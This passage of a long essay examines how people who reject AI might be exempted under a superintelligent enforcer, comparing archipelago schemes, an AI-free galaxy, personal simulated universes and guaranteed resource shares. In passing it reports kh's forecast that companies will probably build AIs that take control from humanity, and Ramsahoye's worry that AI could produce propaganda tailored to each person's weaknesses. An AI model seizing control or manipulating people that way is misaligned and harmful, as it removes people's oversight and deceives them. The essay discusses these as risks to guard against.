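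The same commentary replies that Nozick was describing an ideal state, so the bad behaviour of real ones doesn't count against him. That is a fair answer to worries about selfish officials, but it doesn't settle what a right to leave includes. Even an honest enforcer must decide whether someone who leaves is entitled to only a boat ticket or also a house at the other end.

A singleton has a single agency at the top, which rules out Kukathas's version. An archipelago governed by an AI would have to follow Nozick or the blogger Scott Alexander, who describes the enforcer in more detail.

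### Alexander's UniGov

Alexander begins *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) with the liberal rule that people may do as they like unless they harm others. Read strictly, the rule forbids only things like violence and theft, but he thinks indirect harms are real too. For example, when he was on a diet, colleagues kept leaving open boxes of donuts in the doctors' lounge, and he always took one. If the rule covers harms like this, however, every faction can claim that its opponents damage society and should be stopped, and these arguments never end.

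His solution is for people to separate. A wizard reveals an unknown archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to support itself. Conservatives found one island and social justice activists another, and people who want to lose weight found an island without open boxes of donuts. The wizard then sets up a united government, UniGov, with these powers:

| Power | What UniGov does | Why Alexander thinks it is needed |
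|---|---|---|
| War | Runs an army, paid for by all the communities, that stops any of them from invading another | Everyone gains from peace |
| Externalities | Stops damage that crosses borders, such as carbon emissions, by force if necessary | One community's emissions could destroy another |
| Unwanted contact | Keeps out any media and technology that a community has refused | Outside influence could make a distinctive way of life impossible |
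| Exit | Gives free transport to anyone who asks at its embassy | A daughter may turn out to be everything her parents' community condemns |
| Children | Sets rules for child-rearing and teaches every child about other communities | A child may not know that leaving is possible, or may feel too guilty to go |
| Taxes on leavers | Charges extra tax to people who use a community's costly schools and then move away | Otherwise they would get the benefit without paying for it |
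| New starts | Provides ships for new communities, and a capital that admits everyone | Somebody may dislike every existing community |

UniGov also collects taxes for itself, and Alexander suggests in an aside that it could move money from richer communities to poorer ones. If a community coerces someone to stay, UniGov burns the city and salts its fields.

Alexander says that UniGov does very little, and Unifixion's *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* (2026) describes its mandate as only protecting exit, but the table shows that it does much more. Its power over externalities is particularly hard to limit because it has to decide which effects count as harm, the argument Alexander wanted to avoid. He removes part of that argument by letting each community refuse outside media, and many of the remaining disputes would be about smoke and rivers, where measurements help.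 An archipelago would probably have fewer arguments about harm, but its enforcer would have to settle the rest.

### When the enforcer is an AI

A superintelligent AI could make an archipelago work much better. Thousand Nations' *The Framework is Libertarian, But Any Community Within It Need Not Be* (2009) lists obstacles to putting Nozick's thought experiment into practice. Moving is expensive, there are few places to go, and learning about them takes effort. Communities may also lie to their members about life outside. An AI could carry people anywhere, build them a town when they arrived, and tell them truthfully how people in other communities were doing. This would remove nearly all the expense and difficulty of leaving.

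But it would also weaken people's bargaining power. Alexander hopes the threat of departure will restrain oppressors, because a factory owner whose workers keep leaving has to treat them better. Nozick's conclusion that everyone receives what they contribute also depends on communities wanting members for what they can do. If AI does the work, an owner loses nothing when a worker leaves, and other communities have less reason to take the worker in. A community that bans AI would be an exception, because its members would still need one another.

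The communities would also lose their leverage over the enforcer, because an AI that made its own equipment would not need their contributions. UniGov's army does depend on those contributions, so the communities could at least threaten to stop paying. Even under UniGov, a critic complained in *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex*, the communities pay taxes to a government in which they have no say, and Alexander never explains who controls it.

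Most of the recent writing on archipelagos and AI doesn't put an AI in charge. Unifixion proposes a global agency that would only restrict AI research, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It argues that the IAEA would lose its credibility if campaigners used it to promote feminism in Iran, and that governments with too many tasks do them badly. These are good reasons for limiting a human agency that needs cooperation and has few staff. A superintelligence might need nobody's cooperation and handle a million tasks at once, so the case for limiting it would have to rest on what people like Ruth want.

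*The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (Ramsahoye, 2026) applies Nozick and UniGov to a world after advanced AI, and finds a conflict between two of the enforcer's jobs. Communities need protection from outside influence, since AI might produce propaganda tailored to each person's weaknesses. But a border that keeps out propaganda can also keep out the news that life is better elsewhere. In the extreme case, an AI screens every message that enters, and the community's rulers use technology to design members who never want to leave. Members would still have the right to leave, but nobody would use it. Ramsahoye asks whether a defence could stop the propaganda and let the news through, and leaves the question open.

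Alexander had imagined a border of this kind. In another version of his essay, he says the archipelago began as a role-playing game in which a world government with "transhuman powers" held each homeland to the level of technology it had requested. A homeland that asked for the technology of 1800 would have no radio, and its people would depend on visitors to learn what they were missing.

Ramsahoye would let communities govern themselves only if they allowed people to enter and leave. The global authority might take targeted, non-violent action against a community that trapped its members. Alexander also describes self-governing communities, but his may turn newcomers away. This difference would matter to people who wanted to live without AI, because open entry could bring in neighbours who planned to vote down a ban on AI.

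### Five hundred people who ban AI

Suppose Ruth and 499 others apply for her valley and the hills around it. Their charter bans AI and makes the flock common property. A few years later, factories in a neighbouring community of 200,000 people produce a haze that takes 3 percent of the valley's sunlight, a local nuisance far smaller than the planetary dimming described earlier. Then Owen, whom the community trained as a vet, decides to leave. An enforcer with roughly UniGov's powers would face these decisions in turn:

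| | Decision | What settles it | Whose rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Are 500 people enough to found a community? | The minimum size | Enforcer's |
| 2 | Which land do they get? | The division of territory | Enforcer's |
| 3 | May a trader bring in an AI translator? | The ban in the charter | Community's |
| 4 | Does the haze count as harm? | The limit on externalities | Enforcer's |
| 5 | What must the factory owners do about it? | The choice of remedy | Enforcer's |
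| 6 | May Owen go? | The right to leave | Enforcer's |
| 7 | Does he take any sheep? | Common ownership under the charter | Community's |
| 8 | Is losing his share a penalty for leaving? | The definition of coercion | Enforcer's |
| 9 | Does he owe tax for his training? | The tax on leavers | Enforcer's |
| 10 | May he settle in a town on the coast? | The town's admission rules | Another community's |
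| 11 | May he return after a year? | Readmission under the charter | Community's |

The enforcer applies its own rules in seven of the eleven decisions, the valley's in three and the coastal town's in one. This count understates the valley's freedom because it includes only disputes that reach the enforcer. The 500 decide when to shear, what to teach and how to worship without consulting anybody. But the count does show that the enforcer's rules prevail in a conflict. The valley can keep Owen's share of the flock only because the enforcer doesn't regard the loss as coercion. If it did, its rules would override the charter.

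The haze is harder to deal with. The enforcer could close the factories, but that would put many people out of work for the sake of 500. It could make the owners send hay, but AI-run machines would probably have grown it. Or it could clear the valley's air itself, but then an AI would be working above a community that had banned AI. Ruth had the same problem when compensation meant dealing with the AI she had refused.

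Owen's right to leave also brings the AI into the valley. He needs an embassy where he can apply to leave, and even if people staff it, they report to the AI. If his neighbours lock him in a barn, he can't reach the embassy, so the AI will find out only if somebody tells it or if it is watching. To protect his right to leave more reliably, the AI has to watch the residents more closely, even though they moved there to get away from it.

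### How much the right to leave is worth

Hume (1748), in *Of the Original Contract*, attacked the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He compared them to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Staying on board doesn't mean he accepts the captain's authority.

An archipelago answers Hume's objection that staying is not consent if a person cannot leave, but only for the communities. Owen can move to another island, or to the capital if nobody else will take him, so staying in the valley is a meaningful choice. But the same AI is the enforcer on every island, so he cannot leave its authority by moving, and Hume's objection still applies to it.

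The essayist Constantin calls this kind of move a "mini-exit". In her account, an empire gives people little say over its basic rules but plenty of freedom to follow local customs within them, and leaving the empire is difficult but possible. Leaving a singleton is impossible. Communities in an archipelago have to compete for members, but the enforcer has no competitor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* similarly criticizes Nozick's minimal state as a monopoly on which he places no political or constitutional check.

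Moving between communities can also be hard. Hume doubted that a poor peasant who knew no foreign language and lived from day to day on his wages was free to leave his country. Alexander shares some of this doubt. Americans can move fairly easily among fifty states with different taxes and laws, yet few move for political reasons, because they have homes, jobs and families where they are.

Most of them may be content, but Muldoon's *Local Diversity and Polycentric Democracy* cites census data showing that only about a fifth of Americans who say they want to move actually do. The most common reason for moving is to get a nicer house, and the least common is dissatisfaction with public services. Muldoon proposes a positive right to movement, which would give people money or help in finding a suitable community and employer. An AI could easily provide both. It couldn't compensate Owen for leaving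 his mother behind, though it could make visits easy if the charter allowed them.

Another difficulty, Constantin argues, is that large groups have advantages small ones can't match. People benefit from sharing a language, technical standards and trade routes with millions of others, and those who secede may be free but also poor and vulnerable. She thinks leaving is easy only for people who don't need a big institution or who have another one to join. In most enclaves, the AI could replace what people lost by supplying medicine and machinery to a village of any size. The 500 have refused that help, so they would face all the disadvantages of being a small group. They may think these worth accepting, but their children will face them too.

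Muldoon worries most about the people left behind when others move. When residents leave a town, its tax revenue falls, but running a school or a fire service costs much the same. Shops close, which drives more people away, and those with the most money usually go first. Residents who liked the town lose it, and can no longer afford to move. Muldoon thinks this may be worse than being permanently outvoted, because a minority can at least argue with the majority, whereas these residents have no vote in the communities whose choices ruined them.

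The 500 could do this to the villages they came from, and Owen could do it to the 500 if he was their only vet. Muldoon admits that helping people move might speed up a town's collapse. The enforcer could treat departures as externalities and restrict them, but that would weaken the right to leave, on which the whole scheme depends. Alexander's tax on leavers is a compromise that lets Owen go but charges him for his training. The tax could also pay for a new vet, if one was willing to live without AI.

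### What kind of exemption a community gets

Of the three grades of exemption, an archipelago comes closest to freedom from commands. The AI doesn't tell the 500 how to farm, worship or raise money, but it does order them to keep the peace, let people leave and teach their children about the outside world, and it may tax them. Alexander's supporters would call these demands minor, and for most groups they probably are. For people whose one aim was to have nothing to do with the AI, even these few orders are a serious defeat.

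The valley's residents get less freedom from deliberate interference. The enforcer promises to leave the valley alone except for listed purposes, for which it may inspect the valley, overrule its charter or, if it copies UniGov, destroy it. The residents also have no general freedom from the effects of what others do. The enforcer limits the harm from other communities to a level it chooses, and neither Nozick nor Alexander gives residents a way to limit the enforcer's own effects on them.

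This exemption also belongs to the community, so it may do little for Ruth as an individual. She has exchanged the AI's authority for that of 499 neighbours, who can outvote her about the flock and don't have to let her opt out. She can leave if she falls out with them, but the wizard gives ships only to groups large enough to support themselves, so on her own she would have to join another community or live in the capital.

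## AI-free galaxies and private simulated worlds

No place on Earth is far enough away to exempt Ruth. In *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, the LessWrong writer kh proposes that anyone who starts "fooming" (slang for an AI's rapid improvement of itself) should make sure every living person can go to a galaxy without advanced AI. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy would instead give each person their own simulated world. Either plan would separate Ruth from other people's choices far more completely than an enclave could, but an AI would have to carry it out.

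### A galaxy without advanced AI

Under kh's terms, the ban on AI would last forever, and the only advanced AI in the galaxy would be there to enforce it. Nothing from the rest of the universe could affect the settlers, and they probably shouldn't be able to see what was happening there. They would wake on a planet as much like Earth before AI as possible. Its institutions would be as close to today's as they could be while still working without the many people who stayed behind. Outsiders would not step in, even if the settlers became cruel or were about to kill themselves.

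kh also wants AI to have as little influence as possible on the choice to go. It must not manipulate anyone, and if it already has, it should undo the damage as far as it can. Ideally, it would put the question to the person as she was before advanced AI existed. CEV works in the opposite direction, because it consults a Ruth who knows more than the real one, whereas kh would consult a Ruth who knows less. The earlier Ruth is safe from the AI's persuasion, but she has no idea what she would be giving up. And if the real Ruth has lived under the AI for ten years, probably only the AI could reconstruct who she was before. She would have to trust its account of what she thought before it influenced her.

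The ban might last only 100 or 1,000 years, so that people could reconsider AI after much more thought. A shorter ban would also be easier to define, because a permanent one would have to deal with every borderline case anyone ever invented. For example, it isn't obvious whether someone who gradually replaces her brain with machinery has built an AI.

In another variant, a person splits into two copies, and only one of them leaves. This would help with the departures that threatened Ruth's valley. Her sister and the wool buyer could each send a copy without giving up life in the city, so many more people might go. But both copies would remember making the choice, and each would have to live with only one of its outcomes. The sister who woke in the new galaxy might wish she were the one who had stayed, and she couldn't go back.

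There could also be many galaxies with different rules. Each person might design the starting state of one and invite friends to send copies there. In some galaxies, the AI could have duties beyond enforcing the ban, such as preventing unwanted deaths, supplying science textbooks or protecting a democratic system. kh is wary of these additions because each would change human life a great deal, and thinks people should work out how to live with a change before they make it.

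### Whether humanity would fragment

A commenter on kh's proposal imagined humanity breaking up into a million or a billion galaxies, sorted by how much people wanted to deal with AI. The commenter agreed that people who don't want AI need some protection from it, but thought humanity's unity was valuable and would be lost. They preferred something between perfect isolation and forced participation.

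This is a strong objection to letting everyone design a galaxy, but a weaker one to a single shared galaxy, which would split humanity only in two. kh would like people to go together, partly because human thinking and valuing probably need other people to work properly.

Even two groups would grow apart, however. In a separate note, *on seeing the difference between profound and meaningless radically alien futures*, kh imagines someone who spends a million years learning and reflecting, mostly alone, and then judges a human world that developed without her. She would probably find it bad or empty compared with what it could have been. kh guesses that even two copies of the same person would find each other's conclusions silly after long enough apart. If so, the settlers and the people who stayed would lose contact, and each group might also come to think that the other had wasted its future.

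It doesn't follow that Ruth should have to stay. Making her stay would deny her everything she asked for, while everyone else would lose only a little of something they value if she left. The commenter's worry is a better reason to offer people like her something short of total isolation, which some might prefer, than to refuse isolation to those who still want it.

### How the expansion of the universe could close the border

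A border that nobody can cross or see across would normally need guards. kh suggests that the expansion of the universe might make guards unnecessary if the galaxy were far enough from all other intelligent activity.

The space between groups of galaxies is growing at an accelerating rate, and very distant galaxies already recede from us faster than light. Davis (2025) explains in *The Expanding Universe* that this doesn't violate relativity, because relativity limits speeds measured within a single frame of reference, and recession velocities aren't measured that way. A light signal sent today will never reach a galaxy beyond the *cosmic event horizon*, which Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts at 16.5 billion light years. Nothing that happens today in a galaxy beyond that distance can ever affect us, nor can we affect it by anything we do today.

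A short calculation gives roughly this figure. Imagine a map that shows the galaxies at their present distances. When space has stretched by a factor *a*(*t*), light needs *a*(*t*) years to cross one light year of the map. The total distance it can cover on the map, starting now, is therefore

*R* = ∫ d*t* / *a*(*t*), from *t* = 0 to infinity.

Ord expects the expansion to approach a steady rate at which lengths double every 12 billion years. If it had already reached that rate, *a*(*t*) would be 2^(*t*/12), with *t* in billions of years, and

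*R* = 12 / ln 2 ≈ 17.3 billion light years.

The light never stops, but on a map that expands with the universe, it covers half as much distance in each period of 12 billion years as in the one before. The horizon is slightly closer today than it will eventually be, because the expansion hasn't yet settled to the rate at which distances double every 12 billion years.

Ord calculates that about three galaxies become unreachable for us every year. In roughly 150 billion years, each group of galaxies held together by gravity will be cut off from all the others, beginning what Ord calls the era of isolation. A disaster in one group could then no longer spread to another, and Ord suggests that each outpost might have much more freedom in how it runs itself.

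### Why the settlers would have to sleep

Ruth can't travel straight to a place beyond the horizon, because even light from Earth can't get there, and her ship is slower than light. She has to go to a galaxy within the horizon and wait until expansion carries it out of reach.

Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, offers a simple way to work out when that happens. He puts the horizon at 16.6 billion light years and treats this distance as a budget that both ships and messages use up. A ship that flies a distance *R* at a fraction *v* of the speed of light uses *R*/*v* of the budget, because light could have gone that far in the same time. A message over the same distance then uses *R*. The farthest settlement that can still exchange a signal with home when the ship lands is therefore at

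*R* = 16.6 *v* / (1 + *v*).

At half the speed of light, this comes to 5.5 billion light years, while the ship could eventually reach 8.3 billion. If Ruth settled between those two distances, nothing people on Earth did after her arrival could ever reach her. About 70 percent of the space within the ship's range lies in that zone. Traveling to the nearest part of it would take roughly 20 billion years.

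This would isolate her only from Earth. The AI might also send ships to galaxies near hers, and their inhabitants could reach her much more easily. It could prevent this by leaving a region around her empty, and the region could be smaller if she slept longer. Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies now lie within the horizon and gives the share that passes out of reach after various delays. Applied to Ruth's galaxy, his figures give the following:

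| Settlers wake after | Galaxies whose inhabitants could still reach them |
|---|---|
| 1 billion years | about 16 billion |
| 10 billion years | about 4 billion |
| 150 billion years | those in their own group |

If Ruth woke within a billion years, the AI would have to keep most of the reachable universe empty for her, but if she slept for 150 billion years, it would have to keep others out of only her own group of galaxies. This is presumably why kh says the settlers might spend a long time in *cryosleep*, frozen until conditions are right. The AI could also delay the formation of their galaxy so that they didn't wake among old stars.

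Even then, the settlers could in principle see the outside world. Davis points out that we can see many galaxies that have already crossed our horizon, because the light reaching us left them billions of years ago. Light from Earth would also overtake Ruth's ship, so when she arrived, she could in theory see through her telescopes what the AI had done on Earth for billions of years after she left.

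That old light would never stop arriving, but it would grow dimmer and its wavelength would increase. Ord calculates that after about 2 trillion years, expansion would stretch even gamma rays to wavelengths longer than the whole region anyone could ever observe. The horizon would therefore block new influences long before the old light became undetectable. Settlers who wanted to see no trace of the AI in the sky would have to either sleep much longer or ban large telescopes.

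All these figures depend on the universe's expansion continuing to accelerate. Ord calls this the most widely accepted model but warns that it isn't settled, and that the limits might not hold without acceleration. If they didn't, an AI that had promised permanent isolation would have to enforce it some other way.

### What the AI would have to do first

Before the AI could leave the settlers alone, it would have to do more for them than for almost anyone who stayed, starting with getting them to another galaxy. Ord thinks such journeys would be particularly difficult for flesh-and-blood humans. Olson considers sending human bodies between galaxies enormously expensive and impractical, and would instead send the information needed to rebuild bodies or minds on arrival.

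This would take up very little space. Olson cites estimates that a human brain holds hundreds of terabytes, give or take a factor of ten, while existing methods can store hundreds of petabytes in a gram of DNA. The data for Ruth and her 499 neighbours would fit in about a gram. But Ruth would have to accept that the woman a machine assembled billions of years later was still her. If she refused the AI's medicine, she may also dislike the idea of it rebuilding her from a file.

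The AI would also have to choose the galaxy, build a planet and decide how society there should begin. If 1 percent of humanity went, or 80 million people, a language with 50,000 speakers on Earth might have 500 on the new planet. Some countries would arrive without judges, and others without anyone who could run a power station. The AI could merge countries, retrain people or simplify the machinery, and each choice would shape the new world for generations. It would also have to decide who got Ruth's valley if several people remembered owning parts of it. These decisions are larger than any an archipelago's enforcer would make about the 500, and nobody on the planet could appeal to the AI that made them.

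The settlers' children would have an extra complaint. kh offers the choice to people who are alive now, but the children would be born in the galaxy and couldn't leave, because the isolation that keeps the AI out would also prevent travel out of the galaxy. Alexander's UniGov, by contrast, protects exit partly for children whose parents' community doesn't suit them.

kh doesn't expect any of this to happen. The proposal includes the criticism that people who let an AI improve itself would fail to secure this option even if they tried, and kh agrees with it. kh gives less than a 1 percent chance to a future in which every living person gets a comparable share of resources, because AI companies will probably create AIs that take control from humanity. The main purpose of the proposal is to make people think about what they would be relying on. The AI would have to do something precise and humane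 for trillions of years, and kh thinks that good behaviour in familiar situations and nice essays about ethics are grossly insufficient evidence that it would. kh would rather that people banned AI and slowly became more intelligent themselves.

This doubt is about whether a trustworthy AI would ever exist, and Ruth's case assumes that one does. Another criticism that kh probably accepts is more relevant to her. An AI good enough to offer an AI-free galaxy could probably also offer something better. Ruth might, for example, be happier in her own valley, near her sister, if she could trust the AI to stay out of it.

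### A universe for each person

Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Personal Universes* that aligning an AI with humanity requires learning what each person values, combining those values in a way everyone could accept, and building the result into a machine. He assumes that researchers will solve the first and last problems. But he doubts that anyone can combine everyone's values without sacrificing some people's interests, citing centuries of moral philosophy and mathematical work on voting.

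He would therefore have a superintelligent AI give each person a separate simulated world, instead of combining everyone's values. The AI would keep adjusting each world to its owner's extrapolated wishes. The owner could enter it as a perfect software copy of their mind, or keep a biological body that robots looked after while the AI supplied its experiences. The world could be easy or dangerous, and its owner could be a king or a slave in it. Its other inhabitants could be characters who act like people but experience nothing, so that someone who chose to play a tyrant would have no real victims.

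Many of the earlier conflicts would disappear. Fred could graze the pasture that Ruth wants to keep empty, because each would have a copy. No one would need to decide whose wishes counted for more, and no majority could outvote Ruth about her own valley. People could still visit one another's worlds, or share one if they accepted a common set of values. A shared world would suit each of them less well than a private one, so Yampolskiy would let them "divorce". Sharing would bring back the problem of combining values, but only among people who had chosen each other and could separate.

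Yampolskiy concludes that his scheme is better for every possible agent except those who want other agents' values to be less well satisfied. This exception covers Bob, who wants heretics punished. The AI could show Bob as many punished heretics as he liked in his own world, but he would still object that the real Dave was enjoying himself in another. Yampolskiy suggests that people should probably forget that they are in a simulation, to protect their mental health. If Bob forgot, he would stop complaining because he would believe he had what he wanted, but he still wouldn't have it.

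The exception probably needs to be wider. The two worshippers of Egyptian gods don't want each other to fare badly, but each wants the actual stones to go into the right temple, so simulated stones wouldn't satisfy either of them. Similarly, Ruth wants her sister to visit, and a character who talks exactly like her sister is no substitute if Ruth cares whether anyone is really there. Yampolskiy's argument works best for people who care only about what they experience. He acknowledges that living in a "fake" world might affect people's well-being and says researchers should study this.

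### Who runs the machines

All these worlds would need computers and energy in *base reality*, the physical world outside the simulations. Yampolskiy imagines a superintelligence that serves as the operating system of base reality and gives each simulation resources that don't conflict with the others' needs. He lists possible problems with this superintelligence as a concern and leaves the security of the computers to future work. He also quotes the writer Daniel Faggella, who thinks a singleton might rule the physical world while people lived freely in virtual ones.

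People with separate worlds needn't agree about religion or pasture, but they would still compete for computing power, which is a serious problem for a plan meant to avoid conflict. Yampolskiy cites an estimate by Bostrom that our supercluster of galaxies has enough energy to run trillions of efficient simulations, or at least a hundred for each living person. That would be plenty for Ruth, but the AI would have to turn down someone who wanted a trillion worlds. Dividing computing power is much simpler than combining everyone's values, but someone still has to set the shares. Some people might also try to sabotage other worlds, and Yampolskiy admits that the system would have to withstand them. The AI would therefore need some power over everyone in the simulations, even if they felt free.

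### How much freedom each plan gives

The two plans can be compared by the three grades of exemption:

| Freedom from | AI-free galaxy | Personal universe |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's commands | Nearly complete, apart from the ban on building AI | Nearly complete, apart from limits on resources and sabotage |
| The AI's deliberate interference | High after the settlers wake, except to enforce the ban | Very low, because the AI keeps adjusting the world to its owner |
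| All effects | High for effects from outside, once new signals can't arrive and old light has faded | High for other people's effects, but none for the AI's |

Ruth would hardly notice a difference between the commands she received in an AI-free galaxy and those in a personal universe. In the galaxy, an AI could enforce the ban by making advanced computers fail, and she was never going to build one. In a personal universe, the AI could shape events without telling her to do anything.

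The plans differ much more on interference. The galaxy's AI would have greatly influenced how the settlers' society began, but if it kept to kh's terms, it would then leave them alone unless they tried to build AI. In a personal universe, the AI would decide how every lamb behaved and whether it rained. These would be deliberate choices made for Ruth's benefit, but she asked the AI to leave her alone. She could ask for a world that the AI started and never adjusted. That would be closer to what she wants, though the AI would still have chosen the world's starting conditions and laws of nature.

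A personal universe would protect Ruth from the effects of other people's actions immediately, without her having to sleep for 150 billion years first. It would keep out waste heat and new neighbours. In the galaxy, she would still have to live with the other settlers, who might build a factory upstream, but they would be real people and she could argue with them about it.

Both plans depend on an AI for as long as the separation lasts, but in different ways. If the AI that enforced the galaxy's ban broke down, Ruth would still have her sheep, her neighbours and the sun, though somebody might then build another AI. Her valley in the personal universe would vanish if the AI running it broke down. She might wake up in a body that robots had looked after for decades or, if she had entered as software, not wake up at all.

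## A guaranteed share of resources for each person

A simpler plan would give Ruth property where she already lives, without writing a charter for her valley or moving her to another galaxy. Most of what she wants from an exemption is land, daylight, fodder and time. If she securely owned enough of these, she wouldn't have to ask permission to live as she likes, and she could open her valley to others or keep them out.

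Each person would hold a *reserved share*, a portion of all resources that belongs to them whatever the AI decides to do with the rest. Supporters think that if everyone had one, people would seldom need to agree about how to live.

### Inheritance Day

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed a scheme of this kind in *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that made nanotechnology widely known. He expected self-copying machines, or replicators, to open up the resources of space, and he asked who should own those resources. *Re: Land rights* (Finney, 2001) reproduces the note that gives Drexler's answer.

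If space belonged to whoever used it first, one person could claim every object within reach by releasing a self-replicating machine to rework them. If governments instead kept redividing space equally, the groups with the most children would end up with nearly all of it. So Drexler wanted to divide it equally among everyone alive, but only once. People would own their shares permanently, be free to sell them or give them away, and provide for their own descendants.

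A numerical example illustrates his worry about redividing. Suppose 99 percent of humanity keeps its population steady while the other 1 percent, 80 million people, doubles every 25 years. The growing group would be as large as the rest of humanity after about 165 years. In less than 1,200 years there would be more people than stars, even counting 20 billion galaxies with 400 billion stars in each. Each person would then be entitled to less than one star, even though nobody could have reached most of them by that time.

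Drexler called the date of the division Inheritance Day and suggested April 12, 2011, fifty years after the first human spaceflight and thirty after the first space shuttle flight. If somebody found a way to multiply birth rates by ten before then, the division would take effect immediately, backdated to April 12 of the preceding year. Lewis (2009) called this his favourite proposal for the problem but thought the date was far too soon.

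Drexler thought people could agree on equal division because it stands out among the alternatives, as a round number does. A commenter on Arbital doubts that any division stands out so clearly. One person might want equal weight for everyone now alive, while another might want to include the dead, future generations or animals. A rich person might want shares to follow the influence people already have. The commenter adds that if the aim is to prevent conflict, it is natural to give each person enough that they have no reason to fight, which would favour the powerful.

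### Owning capital when nobody needs your work

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann revived Drexler's plan as a response to machines outperforming people at work. They argue that civilization serves people's interests, though imperfectly, because people have something to offer in exchange. Most people can offer only their skills, and those skills will have little or no economic value once machines do everything better.

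An economy that no longer needs human skill would also grow extremely fast, and so would the returns to capital. If investments doubled every month, £100 would become about £400,000 in a year, while someone with nothing to invest would still have nothing. Peterson and colleagues conclude that everyone needs some capital before this happens. Capital would also give Owen back some of the bargaining power that workers lose when AI does the work.

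They prefer to hand out unclaimed resources because taking property from its owners causes political opposition. Under their plan, Ruth would keep her 50 hectares, and the labourer who helps her at lambing would receive the same share of space as her. Leaving space to whoever claims it first would be wasteful, because rivals would spend resources racing to get there. It could also be dangerous. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a single country or company could use a temporary technological lead to grab unowned resources in the solar system.

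A more modest proposal would give people a stake in the AI economy. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* describes the Foresight Institute's idea of "capital dividend funds", national and regional funds that would own equity in AI infrastructure. A dividend would keep the labourer fed but wouldn't give him control of any particular place, and that control is most of what someone in Ruth's position wants.

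### What trade could fix

People will be bad at guessing which parts of space they want, so the first division will give many resources to the wrong people. Peterson and colleagues answer this with the *Coase theorem*, named after the economist Ronald Coase and based on his 1960 article on social cost. Roughly, if ownership is clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will trade until no further deal could benefit one of them without hurting another, regardless of who owned what at the start.

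Suppose the factory haze that dims Ruth's valley does £60,000 of damage to her and her neighbours, and a filter would cost £40,000. If the residents have a right to clean air, the factory's owner will buy the filter, because that is cheaper than paying for the damage. If the owner has a right to pollute, the residents will pay him between £40,000 and £60,000 to install it. The air gets cleaned either way, but who holds the right determines who pays.

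The theorem therefore gives no reason to make the shares equal. Finney saw this and remarked that "you might as well have the Pope divide everything up." Equal shares need a separate justification, based on fairness or on people's need for capital.

The assumption that bargaining costs nothing matters just as much. Suppose getting 500 people to agree on a payment would cost £30,000 in meetings and legal work. The filter is worth only £20,000 more than it costs, so if the owner has the right to pollute, the deal falls through and the haze stays. Peterson and colleagues state the assumption but don't examine how far it would hold for the owners of a universe. An AI could negotiate at almost no cost for everyone except people who refuse to deal with it. But messages still couldn't travel faster than light, so owners in different galaxies might wait millions of years for a reply.

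Trade works worst for things that nobody can own separately, such as the climate. The AI could cap the world's waste heat at 1 percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs, about 1,220 terawatts, and give each person an equal right to produce it. Each share would be roughly 150 kilowatts, some sixty times what the average person uses now. A person could refuse to use or sell their share, but this would reduce the total by only one part in eight billion, and they would still live with practically the same warming. If each person had a veto instead, anyone who wanted to produce heat would have to buy the consent of everyone else on Earth.

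### How large a share could be

These shares could be enormous. In *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, kh assumes there are roughly ten reachable galaxies for every living person. kh doesn't insist on equal division, but thinks an AI's rapid self-improvement would have massively failed if anyone ended up with less than a thousandth of an equal share. That minimum is a hundredth of a galaxy, so 100 people could pool their shares and have a galaxy to themselves.

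The shares are smaller under Ord's estimate of 20 billion reachable galaxies. Divided among 8 billion people, that is 2.5 galaxies each, and kh's minimum falls to 1/400 of a galaxy. Ruth and her 499 neighbours would still have enough for a whole galaxy, since their minimum shares add up to 1.25.

| | If there are 10 galaxies per person | If there are 2.5 galaxies per person |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share | 10 galaxies | 2.5 galaxies |
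| kh's minimum | 1/100 of a galaxy | 1/400 of a galaxy |
| People needed to pool one galaxy | 100 | 400 |
| What 500 people would hold at the minimum | 5 galaxies | 1.25 galaxies |

Peterson and colleagues quote a thought experiment from Jaan Tallinn, a philanthropist who funds work on AI risk. Humanity negotiates with a powerful alien fleet that doesn't care about humans, and gets only one galaxy out of 100 billion. Tallinn calculates that this would still give everyone alive 50 star systems. A star like the sun produces nearly 19 trillion times as much energy as all of humanity uses today.

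So an AI could be extremely generous to people like Ruth while giving up very little. But a large share helps most when one place will do as well as another, and Ruth wants one particular valley. Fred would also receive 50 star systems, but if he still wanted the same pasture, neither of them would be any closer to getting it.

### What "equal" means when people want different things

Drexler left it to lawyers to define equal division. Mathematicians and economists have since worked out much of what it could mean, starting from the fact that people value the same thing differently. A division among *n* people is *proportional* if each thinks their own part is worth at least 1/*n* of the whole. It is *envy-free* if nobody would rather have someone else's part. Suppose Ruth, Fred and Owen divide a hillside, and Ruth thinks her part has a third of the value, Fred's a half and Owen's a sixth.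 Her part is large enough for a proportional division, but the division is not envy-free because she would rather have Fred's.

For two people, *cut-and-choose* gives both results. One person divides the whole into two piles and the other chooses first. Say Ruth and Fred are dividing 100 hectares of pasture and 100 hectares of woodland. Out of 100 points, Ruth gives the pasture 80 and the woodland 20, while Fred gives the pasture 40 and the woodland 60. Ruth doesn't know what Fred likes, so she makes two piles that are equally good for her:

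| Pile | Worth to Ruth | Worth to Fred |
|---|---|---|
| 62.5 hectares of pasture | 50 | 25 |
| 37.5 hectares of pasture and all the woodland | 50 | 75 |

Fred takes the pile with the woodland. He has 75 points and Ruth has 50, and neither wants to swap. If they had split each kind of land in half, each would have had 50. If Ruth had known Fred's tastes, she could have put all the pasture in one pile and all the woodland in the other. She would then have had 80 points and he would have had 60. But if she had guessed his tastes wrong, he might have taken the pasture and left her with 20.

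The method also protects the chooser from a much cleverer opponent. If a superintelligence made the piles and Ruth chose, she would still get at least half by her own estimate, as long as she could tell what was in each pile.

Proportional division is still manageable for eight billion people. In a procedure that Shimon Even and Azaria Paz published in 1984, everyone marks the point that splits a line of goods into two halves they value equally. Someone then cuts the line at the middle mark. The people whose marks fall to the left of the cut share the left part, the others share the right, and each group repeats the process. After 33 rounds, everyone has a piece they consider worth at least one eight-billionth of the whole.

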